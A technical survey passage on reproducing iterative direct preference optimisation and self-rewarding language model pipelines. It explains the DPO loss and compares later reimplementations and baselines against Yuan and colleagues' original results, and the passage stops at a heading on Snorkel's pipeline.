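# Reproducibility of iterative direct preference optimisation pipelines

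## How iterative preference training works and what counts as reproducing it

Iterative direct preference optimisation trains a language model in rounds. In each round, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones. The retrained model then writes the answers for the next round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that three such rounds took Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, past GPT-4 0613 on a public leaderboard, and other groups soon published gains from similar pipelines. It is harder to establish whether the gains return when somebody else runs the training, because a pipeline has many parts and a change in any of them can change the result.

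### From pretraining to preference pairs

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue whatever text it receives, which differs from following a user's instructions (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). Supervised fine-tuning closes much of that gap by training the model on prompts paired with good answers, which it learns to reproduce one word fragment at a time. Because every answer is an example to imitate, the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

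Preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, supply that signal. They also take less effort to gather than example answers, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to write a good one. A control experiment in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe another model's internal activations in words, gives an idea of how much the rejected answers contribute. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone brought only marginal improvement, while preference training on the full pairs brought much larger gains.

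The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Engineers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. They fit it so that the chosen answer in each pair tends to get the higher reward. In the usual formulation, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring answers while a penalty keeps the language model near its starting point. This works, but the standard version has to hold four models in memory at once, by Wang and colleagues' count.

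### The DPO loss

DPO pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result about that objective. If the rewards were given, the best possible model would be the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the whole rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Nobody can compute the prompt term in practice. But a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a programmer can write in a few lines:

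$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it.
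- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model, a frozen copy, assigns to the same answer.
- $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of answer $y$: the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the reference model.
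- $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

If β = 0.1 and training has brought the chosen answer's log-ratio to +2 and the rejected answer's to −3, the chosen answer is about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about a twentieth as probable. The margin inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, so the sigmoid is about 0.62 and the loss on this pair is about 0.47. Before the first update, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is about 0.69.

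β scales that margin. With β = 0.5, the same two log-ratios would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of about 0.08, and the pair would contribute very little further gradient. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, because the model needs to move less to reduce the loss by the same amount. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the most weight in the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

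The loss depends on the gap between the two log-ratios and ignores their level. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss, 0.47, as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the chosen answer has lost almost two thirds of its probability. Lambert describes this as a subtle risk of DPO in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, and illustrates it with a run of the small open model Olmo 1B. Comparing loss curves is therefore not enough to check a repetition against the original, since two runs can have matching curves and still produce rather different models.

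### The loop, step by step

In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outlined, sampling happens once. The reference model writes two answers per prompt, people label them, and training runs on the resulting dataset. Iterative DPO repeats the whole procedure with the improved model:

1. Choose the prompts for the round, either new ones or the same ones again.
2. Let the current model write several answers to each prompt.
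3. Have the judge score the answers or compare them with one another.
4. Turn the judgements into pairs. A common rule takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected; prompts on which all answers come out equal yield no pair.
5. Train the model on these pairs with the DPO loss.
6. Put the retrained model in the place of the current one and return to step 1.

Each round normally starts from the weights trained in the previous one, but papers differ in what else they carry over. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features found inside a neural network, uses one common arrangement over two rounds. In round one, the fine-tuned model is both the starting point and the reference. The model trained in round one then generates new preference pairs and becomes the reference for round two. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) follows the same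 pattern for a text-to-speech system, with 200 new human-labelled pairs in each round and no reuse of old ones.

The choice of reference model changes what β limits. If each round uses its starting model as the reference, both log-ratios start at zero every round, so β limits how far the model moves in that round, and nothing in the loss limits its total distance from the original model. With a fixed reference, β limits the total distance. The same β value, such as 0.1, can therefore have quite different effects in two pipelines.

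Starting each round from the previous round's model also lets side effects build up. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examined this in a simplified loop with no judge, where the chosen answers come from a model with a planted trait and the rejected answers come from the initial model. When each cycle started from the previous cycle's model, two of the traits studied tended to grow from cycle to cycle, and in some runs they ended at an extreme. An outside judge also usually stays the same between rounds, so its errors carry over. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) warns that repeated training on signals from one AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

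The number of rounds is part of the procedure. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used up to six rounds, stopped once the gain on validation data became small, and kept the checkpoint that performed best on that data, which may not be the last. Fixing three rounds in advance and reporting the third is a different procedure.

### Fixed data, rounds and continuous sampling

One-off DPO, or offline DPO, trains on a dataset completed before training begins. The answers may come from other models, and even those from the model itself go out of date as its weights change. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a fully online version by Guo and colleagues, in which the current model writes two answers at every training step and a second language model picks the better one. Iterative DPO lies between these. Its data are on-policy at the start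 of each round, meaning that they come from the model in training or a very recent version of it, but they go out of date as the model changes during the round.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used a single parameter, *s*, to control how online the training is. It is the number of weight updates between each time the sampling model receives the newly trained weights. Training is fully online when *s* = 1 and offline when *s* is infinite. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended chat, with a reward model as judge, and on mathematics, with an automatic answer checker.

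The chat models were graded by win rate, the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's. A win rate of 50% means that the evaluator prefers the trained model's answers as often as the opponent's.

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers and the opponent's were equally long. It does this by statistically adjusting for the evaluator's bias towards longer answers.

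| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate, % | Accuracy on Math500, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| New weights every 100 updates | too unstable | 58.9 |
| New weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Fully online DPO | 83.1 | 58.7 |

Fresh answers helped on both tasks, and by a great deal in chat, but sampling from weights up to ten updates old worked about as well as sampling from the latest ones. This is good evidence for the idea behind iterative DPO, but less direct evidence for its usual form, in which each round is at least one full pass over the data. In the chat experiment a full pass took 32 updates, and the only setting that refreshed the sampling weights less often than that, every 100 updates, was too unstable with the training settings used. The study also covers only one starting model, as Lanchantin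 and colleagues acknowledge.

Terminology in this area is loose. Wang and colleagues class iterative DPO as an on-policy method, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* groups iterative and online variants together, and Lanchantin and colleagues prefer the term "semi-online". None of these labels specifies the number of updates between rounds of sampling, which is needed to reproduce a pipeline.

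### Reruns, reimplementations and transfer tests

People use "reproduction" for at least three activities, and a failure means something different in each.

A rerun uses the original authors' code, data and settings. If it fails to reproduce the published number, the idea may still be sound, but the number is in doubt. It may have depended on luck, on a setting missing from the released files, or on an outside component that has since changed, such as a judge available only through a company's servers. Luck can have a very large effect. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran online DPO on Gemma-2B, a small open model, to make it less harmful, choosing the training pairs at random. With one of their judges, accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average. The standard deviation was 15.90, because the model collapsed under some random seeds and held up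 under others. A single rerun of that experiment would therefore show very little, whatever the result. Oh and colleagues released their code, training recipes and model checkpoints, so a rerun with many seeds is possible.

A reimplementation uses new code written from the published description. A failed reimplementation has more possible causes than a failed rerun. The description may omit a necessary step, the new code may contain a mistake, or the original code may have contained a mistake that happened to help. These are difficult to tell apart without the original code. A successful reimplementation is more informative than a successful rerun because it shows that the method as described is enough to produce the gain.

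The final grading needs as much care as the training. When Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the evaluator GPT-4-1106 with GPT-4o, the length-controlled win rate of their fully online model fell from 83.1 to the low sixties. Another group could reproduce that pipeline perfectly, grade the model with GPT-4o, and conclude that their result was more than 20 points too low.

In a transfer test, researchers try the same method on a different model, dataset or judge. If the transfer fails, the original result still stands but supports a narrower claim. Such limits matter a good deal in the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning for language models. *Mirage or Method?* examines several striking findings from that field, including that a single training example can match a whole dataset and that rewards need not be very accurate. It attributes the conflicting conclusions to how well the model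 suits the task.

Reproduction attempts rarely fit just one category. A group that writes new code usually also picks a newer model and whichever judge it can afford, so its attempt is both a reimplementation and a transfer test. If such an attempt succeeds, it is strong evidence for the original result, but a failure has too many possible causes to count heavily against the original paper.

### Why a rival's baseline is weaker evidence

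Much of what is known about iterative DPO comes from papers that propose other methods and use iterative DPO as a baseline. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a typical example, proposes merging the models from earlier rounds to form each round's reference model. Its plain iterative DPO baseline reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.7 in the second round and fell to 23.4 in the third, while the proposed method rose to 38.8.

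There are several reasons not to treat such a figure as a replication. The most obvious is that researchers have much more incentive to find good settings for their own method than for the one they hope to beat. The baseline also tends to run on the new paper's choice of model, prompts and judge, so it tests whether a generic recipe transfers to a new setup. There is usually no earlier result to match, so no outcome would count as a failure to reproduce it. Finally, the gap between the methods depends on which rounds are compared. In *TPMM-DPO*, it is 15.4 points at round three but 10.1 against the baseline's best round, where a practitioner who checked validation scores might well have stopped.

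Faulty baselines are well documented in a related field, reinforcement learning for language models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers and found that most had substantially under-reported how well the models scored before the reinforcement learning. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model when the latter was evaluated correctly. Those papers were not about iterative DPO, and the faulty baselines were starting models, not competing methods. But a starting model is about the easiest baseline to get right because it needs no further training, while a competing multi-round pipeline offers many more chances for error.

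Baselines still provide some evidence, especially when a result goes against the interest of whoever reports it. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* favours iterative DPO but also reports a decline in round three. The system's Elo rating, a score computed from listeners' preferences, fell from 1190.1 to 1064.2, although its transcription error rate kept improving. Because a poor third round does not help the paper's case, this decline deserves more trust than the one in *TPMM-DPO*, even though it comes from speech and from only 200 pairs a round. When several baselines from unconnected groups show an effect in the same direction, the direction is probably right, but their agreement does not establish the size of the effect.

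### Where the method stands in 2026

Meta's Llama 3, a leading open model of 2024, was developed partly through multi-round preference training. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe six rounds, in each of which Meta trained a reward model, sampled many answers per prompt, kept the best for supervised fine-tuning and finished with DPO. The best models from one round seeded the next.

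In early 2025, DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage of training. Several of 2026's most prominent recipes, including those for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, train ten or more specialist models and then distil them into one. The final model learns from the specialists' evaluations of its own outputs. These methods still use the loop of sampling, scoring and optimising, and *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) still depicts post-training as a series of such rounds, with DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers.

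In open models, DPO is now mostly a single training stage. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used it after supervised fine-tuning, and Liquid AI's LFM2 applied a variant to semi-online data. Lambert says in the lecture that a team can get a solid model out of DPO, though not the best one. This picture is less certain for closed models, because the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, as Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Multi-round DPO also continues in specialised research to improve one narrow skill on a modest budget. *SAEExplainer* and *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, both from 2026, are examples.

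## Pipelines in which the model judges itself, and attempts to repeat them

In a self-rewarding pipeline, the model that writes the answers also scores them. Nobody has to label new data once training starts, and the judge can improve along with the model, whereas an outside reward model normally stays fixed. Yuan and colleagues reported that training Llama 2 70B this way improved both its answers and its judging. Five later projects built their own versions, but only one set out simply to repeat the original. The other four used it as a baseline for their own methods, so most of the evidence on whether the pipeline can be repeated comes from baseline runs and shares their weaknesses.

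### The original recipe

Yuan and colleagues began with the pretrained model and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. The first set held 3,200 prompts with top-ranked English answers and taught the model to follow instructions. The second held 1,630 examples of judging, which trained the model to take scoring instructions, a prompt and an answer, and write a short justification followed by a score out of 5.

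Open Assistant has rankings but no written justifications, so the group had a model write them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on the 3,200 instruction examples, asked it to score the ranked answers, and kept its evaluations only where the scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. They also discarded some examples with a score of 4, the most common score, because there were too many of them.

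Under the scoring instructions, an answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous. The wording matters, since a different five-point prompt did far worse in preliminary tests.

Supervised fine-tuning on both sets produced a model called M1. Each DPO round then went as follows:

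1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stayed fixed throughout, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt, at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting for how random the sampling is).
3. The same model scored each answer three times, and the group averaged the three scores.
4. The group paired the best answer with the worst and discarded ties.
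5. DPO ran with β = 0.1, batches of 16 and a learning rate that fell from 1e-6 to 1e-7. After every 200 updates the group saved a checkpoint, and Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compared its answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. They used these comparisons to decide when to stop.

The round that started from M1 used 3,964 pairs and produced M2. The next used 6,942 pairs and produced M3. Yuan and colleagues count the supervised stage as iteration 1, so their "three iterations" include only two passes of sampling, judging and retraining. A third DPO round in a later paper therefore goes one round further than theirs.

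The pipeline also depends on outside models more than its name suggests. Llama 2-Chat, which wrote the prompts, was trained on more than a million human annotations. Claude 2 scored no training pairs, but it influenced which checkpoint was selected. It compared checkpoints using the prompt from AlpacaEval, the same benchmark used for the headline results. A repetition that leaves out this selection step is missing something that probably helped the final score.

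### What the original found

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with one from GPT-4 Turbo. MT-Bench is a set of multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. The last column shows how often the model's scores put two Open Assistant answers in the same order as people did.

| Model | DPO rounds | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, % | Mean answer length, characters | MT-Bench | Agreement with human rankings, % |
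|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 9.94 | 1,092 | 6.78 | 78.7 |
| M2 | 1 | 15.38 | 1,552 | 7.01 | 80.4 |
| M3 | 2 | 20.44 | 2,552 | 7.25 | 81.7 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became more than twice as long, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher. The win rates are not adjusted for length because the length-controlled version of the benchmark came out after the paper. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have contributed to the gain, but their results don't show how much.

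A small human study found the same trend as the GPT-4 evaluation, with later models having a larger advantage over a baseline fine-tuned on the 3,200 instruction examples alone. Three people compared each model's answers to 50 prompts with the baseline's, without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided each comparison. But the judges were the authors, 50 prompts is a small sample, and human readers can also be swayed by length.

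Scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly held steady or slipped. The average over five of these tests fell from 61.3 for M1 to 58.2 for M3. The five were ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA, SIQA (social reasoning) and GSM8K (arithmetic). The group had expected little gain, since prompts in the style of Open Assistant have little to do with such tasks.

The evidence that the judge improves during DPO is weaker than the table suggests, because most of the gain came earlier. Training on 1,630 judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two DPO rounds added only another 3 points. In a control run without the judging examples, the model gave most answers a score of 4, so few differed enough to form a pair, leaving 541 pairs for one round and 429 for the next. The control models still improved but lagged far behind those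 in the main run, so a replication that skips the judge's training repeats a much weaker pipeline.

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and noted that they had tried only one setting, with a single base model and two DPO rounds. They published the full scoring prompt and most of the sampling and training settings, and both Llama 2 and Open Assistant are openly available. Their paper has no link to code, trained models, the judging examples or the generated pairs. It also does not specify the reference model or the number of updates after which each round stopped. An outside group could therefore try to reimplement the pipeline but could not rerun the original. Training a 70B model is also expensive, and all five later projects used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters.

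### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge too

The closest follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), shares four authors with the original paper and uses its judging examples and generated prompts. Wu and colleagues argued that the original method trains the model to write better answers, but that any improvement in its judging is incidental. If the judging doesn't improve, the gains should run out quickly.

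Their solution gives the model a third job, that of meta-judge, in which it compares two judgements of the same answer. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned it on the judging examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. The average scores produced pairs of answers, much as before. Pairs of judgements came from a separate procedure:

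1. For each prompt, take the answer whose 11 scores vary the most.
2. Have the model compare the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and say which one applies the scoring rules better.
3. Correct for position. If the judgement shown first wins 60% of all comparisons, a win in first place counts as 0.4 and a win in second place as 0.6.
4. Give each judgement an Elo rating, fitted so that the differences between ratings best predict the wins. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, applied to judgements.
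5. Pair the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one, and drop the pair if the chosen judgement is too long.

DPO used both kinds of pair in rounds 1 and 2, and only answer pairs in rounds 3 and 4. After one round of training, the meta-judge had become more biased towards high scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score in 97.7% of cases, up from 63.0%, and the judge's scores drifted towards 5.

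Wu and colleagues also added a mechanism to stop answers from growing longer. It treats all answers with scores close to the top as equally good and picks the shortest as the chosen answer, and the longest of those near the bottom as the rejected one. A parameter, ρ, sets how close a score must be. If scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.1, any answer between 4.8 and 5 counts as a top answer. The mechanism is off when ρ is 0.

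Meta-Rewarding Language Models also ran the self-rewarding pipeline on the same model, without the pairs of judgements, as a baseline. The baseline's length-controlled win rate rose from 25.47% after supervised fine-tuning to 26.93, 30.38, 34.87 and 35.49% over the four rounds, while Meta-Rewarding reached 39.44%. The baseline's answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so extra length does not explain its ten-point gain.

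This is the best evidence that a model can improve by judging itself. It is also a little surprising, because the published settings set ρ to zero for the baseline's first three rounds. In round 1 the group instead removed pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters. Most of the gain therefore came with little or no length control. The choice of checkpoint may have helped. Each round ran for ten passes over the data, and the group kept the models from passes 5, 1, 2 and 2 in rounds 1 to 4, without stating how it chose them.

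The baseline did less well on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, its score rose from 24.2% to 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each figure. On MT-Bench it ended at 8.03, slightly below the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 8.12.

The baseline did not clearly reproduce the original finding that judging improves as a by-product of training. The judge's agreement with human rankings was 63.2% before the first round and 61.5% after the fourth. Its agreement with GPT-4 rose overall on pairs it had picked out itself, but showed no steady trend on pairs GPT-4 had picked. Even with explicit training in judging, Meta-Rewarding's judge reached 66.6% agreement with people in round 2 and was back at 63.0% by round 4. The human test covered only 190 prompts, so small differences mean little, but Yuan and colleagues had based their claim on a rise of only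 3 points.

### The Oxen.ai reimplementation

Only one project set out to repeat the original, a community effort around Oxen.ai, which makes a version-control tool for data. *How to train Mistral 7B as a "Self-Rewarding Language Model"* describes the reimplementation, which used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and cost about $30 to run. The code and data are public.

To keep the cost low, the group made several changes. They stored the model's weights in 4-bit precision and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They used about 1,000 new prompts, written by the model being trained, and cut every answer off at 224 tokens (word fragments), which they acknowledged was too short for some questions. They also changed the judge's prompt, adding a rule that gave a zero to any repetitive or wordy answer and requiring the judge to state the score before the justification.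 The original prompt asked for the justification first, so the model could base its score on reasoning it had already written out. The resulting judge gave many 4s and 5s.

This project did not measure whether the model improved, although people sometimes cite it as a replication. The script covers a single DPO round, and the repository's README lists the loop over further rounds as still to do. Oxen.ai wrote that "the pipeline works", that some benchmarking remained, and that a test such as MT-Bench would help show whether the model was improving. The project showed that the published description is complete enough to build from, but it provides no evidence for or against the reported gains.

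### CREAM: scoring by probability

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, doubted that small models could follow a scoring prompt reliably. In their main self-rewarding baseline, the model therefore scores an answer by its DPO log-ratio relative to the initial model, often called the implicit reward, without generating any text.

They trained versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters on prompts from Open Assistant and from the training sets of five benchmarks, with five answers per prompt. They then measured average accuracy on those benchmarks:

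| Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Llama-2 | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |

The drop in accuracy does not contradict Yuan and colleagues, who claimed better chat answers and no gain on these five benchmarks. The original model's average on the same benchmarks also fell, from 61.3 to 58.2. The drop on Llama-2 is still strikingly large, especially as the training prompts came largely from the benchmarks' own training sets. The prompted version of the baseline, which is closer to the original, began to lose accuracy in its first round.

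In a control run, Wang, He and colleagues replaced the self-judge with an outside reward model that also had access to the correct answers, and Llama-2's score rose to 59.35 after two rounds. The rest of the training pipeline evidently worked, so the problem was the model's judgements. These judgements were also unstable. In the first comparison between successive versions of Llama-3, the two versions agreed on both the best and the worst of five answers for only 3% of prompts, compared with the 5% expected from random rankings.

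Their remedy, CREAM, makes training more cautious when successive versions of the model disagree. It compares the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Averaged over all prompts and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this gives a consistency rate *C*. The loss then mixes each pair with its own reverse:

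$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

With *C* = 1, this is ordinary DPO. With *C* = 0.5, the two terms balance, and the model learns to treat the answers as equally good. For values in between, training stops widening the gap between the answers once the model's implied probability that the chosen answer is better reaches *C*. After two rounds of CREAM, Llama-3 scored 83.37 and Llama-2 scored 50.51.

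The comparison probably understates the baseline somewhat. When the group changed one setting, scaling the DPO loss down to a quarter, the baseline's second-round average on Llama-3 rose slightly, from 80.71 to 81.32.

### Two baselines with a prompted judge

Two further papers kept the scoring prompt and the AlpacaEval 2 test, and so come closer to the original.

In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote all their baselines themselves because they found no open-source code or dataset. They used Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, with 4,000 prompts per round and four answers per prompt. They took the scores for the judging examples from a much larger outside model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

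Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, started from Llama-3-8B-DPO and Zephyr-7B-beta, two models already trained with DPO on an existing preference dataset. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and used the same prompts in every round. They did not train the model as a judge, reasoning that it could already follow the scoring instructions.

| Base model | Win rate, % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
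|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | length-controlled | 10.65 | 12.58 | 11.37 | 10.74 |
| | raw | 6.35 | 7.33 | 7.58 | 7.22 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | length-controlled | 23.52 | 26.74 | 24.82 | 24.01 |
| | raw | 16.14 | 26.09 | 27.20 | 28.44 |
| Llama-3-8B-DPO | length-controlled | 18.20 | 20.30 | 21.80 | 16.86 |
| | raw | 15.50 | 21.31 | 22.42 | 19.78 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | length-controlled | 12.69 | 15.36 | 14.14 | 13.95 |
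| | raw | 10.71 | 17.81 | 17.89 | 17.23 |

The raw results of the run on Mistral-7B-Instruct closely resemble the original's. Its raw win rate rose by 12.3 points, against 10.5 for Llama 2 70B, and its answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Almost none of the gain remains after the benchmark adjusts for length, so the pipeline can produce the original's pattern of raw scores with hardly any real improvement. This does not prove that the original gain was mostly due to length, because a 70B model may well be a better judge.

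The plain Mistral-7B barely improved on either measure, probably because it judged answers poorly. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, Zhou and colleagues found that it picked the better answer about half the time, no better than guessing. The instruction-tuned version was right about 60% of the time. They also compared the prompted judge with the implicit reward of the same Mistral-7B and found that the two disagreed on about half of all pairs. Their method trains the two to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do. It reached length-controlled win rates of 24.92% on Mistral-7B and 35.02% on the instruction-tuned version.

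On Zephyr, the length-controlled win rate fell in every round after the first, though it stayed above its starting point. On Llama-3-8B-DPO, it rose for two rounds and then dropped below its starting point. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds, so they did not test the stage at which this drop occurred.

Chen and colleagues also tried continuing DPO on the old preference data, with no self-judging. When they updated the reference model each round, Llama-3-8B-DPO reached length-controlled scores of 22.29 and 22.50%, slightly higher than with self-judging. The earlier length-controlled gain on that model may therefore owe nothing to the new judgements. On Arena-Hard, however, self-judging scored higher, at 27.99% after two rounds against 23.55% for the old data. On Zephyr, the score from continued training on the old data fell below 5% in the second round, and self-judging did clearly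 better.

There is less reason than usual to suspect careless tuning here, because Chen and colleagues chose β separately for each method and model. They did so on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which should, if anything, raise the baseline's score. Their own method, DICE, also declined in the third round. It scores answers by the implicit reward minus a length penalty, set so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long on average, and it mixes in some of the old preference data. Its score fell from 27.55% in round 2 to 20.61% in round 3 on Llama-3-8B-DPO, and from 20.71% to 14.02% on Zephyr. This result is fairly credible because it counts against their own method. They suspected that reusing the same prompts was part of the cause.

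### What each version changed

The table covers the original and the self-judging runs of the five later projects. The original used two DPO rounds, so the last column gives the change from the model before the first round to the model after the second. "LC" stands for length-controlled.

| Version | Base model | Judge | Answers per prompt | DPO rounds | Change after two rounds, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
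| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Scoring prompt, 1,630 judging examples, mean of 3 scores | 4 | 2 | Raw +10.5; no LC figure |
| Wu and colleagues, baseline | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Same prompt and examples, mean of 11 scores | 7 | 4 | Raw +4.7; LC +4.9 |
| Oxen.ai | Mistral 7B | Altered prompt, 1,775 judging examples | 4 (same) | 1 | Not measured |
| Wang, He and colleagues, baseline | Llama-3 and Llama-2, about 7B | Implicit reward, no scoring prompt | 5 | 5 and 2 | Accuracy +0.5 and −9.3 |
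| Zhou and colleagues, baseline | Mistral-7B | Nearly the same prompt, 2,000 examples scored by a larger model | 4 (same) | 3 | Raw +1.2; LC +0.7 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | As for Mistral-7B | 4 (same) | 3 | Raw +11.1; LC +1.3 |
| Chen and colleagues, baseline | Llama-3-8B-DPO | Nearly the same prompt, no judging examples | 16 | 3 | Raw +6.9; LC +3.6 |
| | Zephyr-7B-beta | As for Llama-3-8B-DPO | 16 | 3 | Raw +7.2; LC +1.5 |

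The most tested claim is that two rounds of self-judging raise the win rate. The win rate rose in all five runs that had a prompted judge and an AlpacaEval score, even after adjustment for length, but the size of the gain varied. Three of the five length-controlled gains are below 2 points, and the largest comes from the group that shares authors and data with the original. That group also used a learning rate ten times that of Zhou and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, and averaged far more scores per answer than the original. No experiment tests these differences separately, so it is impossible to say which of them produced the larger gain.

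The claim that the judge improves from round to round has been tested less and has less support. Wu and colleagues found no lasting rise in the judge's agreement with people, and the judges in the Mistral runs were poor throughout.

Nobody in this group of projects tested the pipeline on a 70B model or repeated the comparison by human readers. Wang, He and colleagues suggested that a scoring prompt may work only for larger models such as Llama 70B. If they are right, we should expect weak results on small models, and the original finding could still hold at its original scale.

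## Pipelines with an outside reward model, and attempts to repeat them

With a separate reward model, a small model doesn't have to grade its own answers, which small models in the self-rewarding projects often did poorly. Attempts to repeat this kind of pipeline also follow the original more closely than attempts to repeat self-rewarding ones. Two papers describe rebuilds of a pipeline from the company Snorkel AI with the same starting model, prompts and judge, and three other groups ran their own versions. All found that training improved on the starting model, but they disagree about how much the second and third rounds add.

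### Where iterative DPO came from

Iterative DPO is slightly older than the self-rewarding pipeline. It goes back to a 2023 paper by Xu, Lee, Sukhbaatar and Weston, which was mainly about a different training loss, the Pairwise Cringe loss. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) describe that paper's loop, in which the current model generates a new preference dataset and training combines the newly labelled pairs with the original ones. Xu and colleagues also ran an iterative version of DPO, which beat both one-off DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm).

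Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trace iterative DPO to the same paper. In the version they describe, engineers first fit a reward model to existing preference pairs, then use it to judge the answers in every round. Three of the four Pairwise Cringe authors later co-wrote the self-rewarding paper, in which the language model replaced the separate reward model as judge.

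Xiong and colleagues published a theoretical analysis of a variant in the same year. Their version keeps the reference model fixed and restarts each round's training from the original model, so a trained model is used only to generate the next batch of answers. Several of them later worked on RLHF Workflow, the most fully documented pipeline of this kind.

### Snorkel's pipeline

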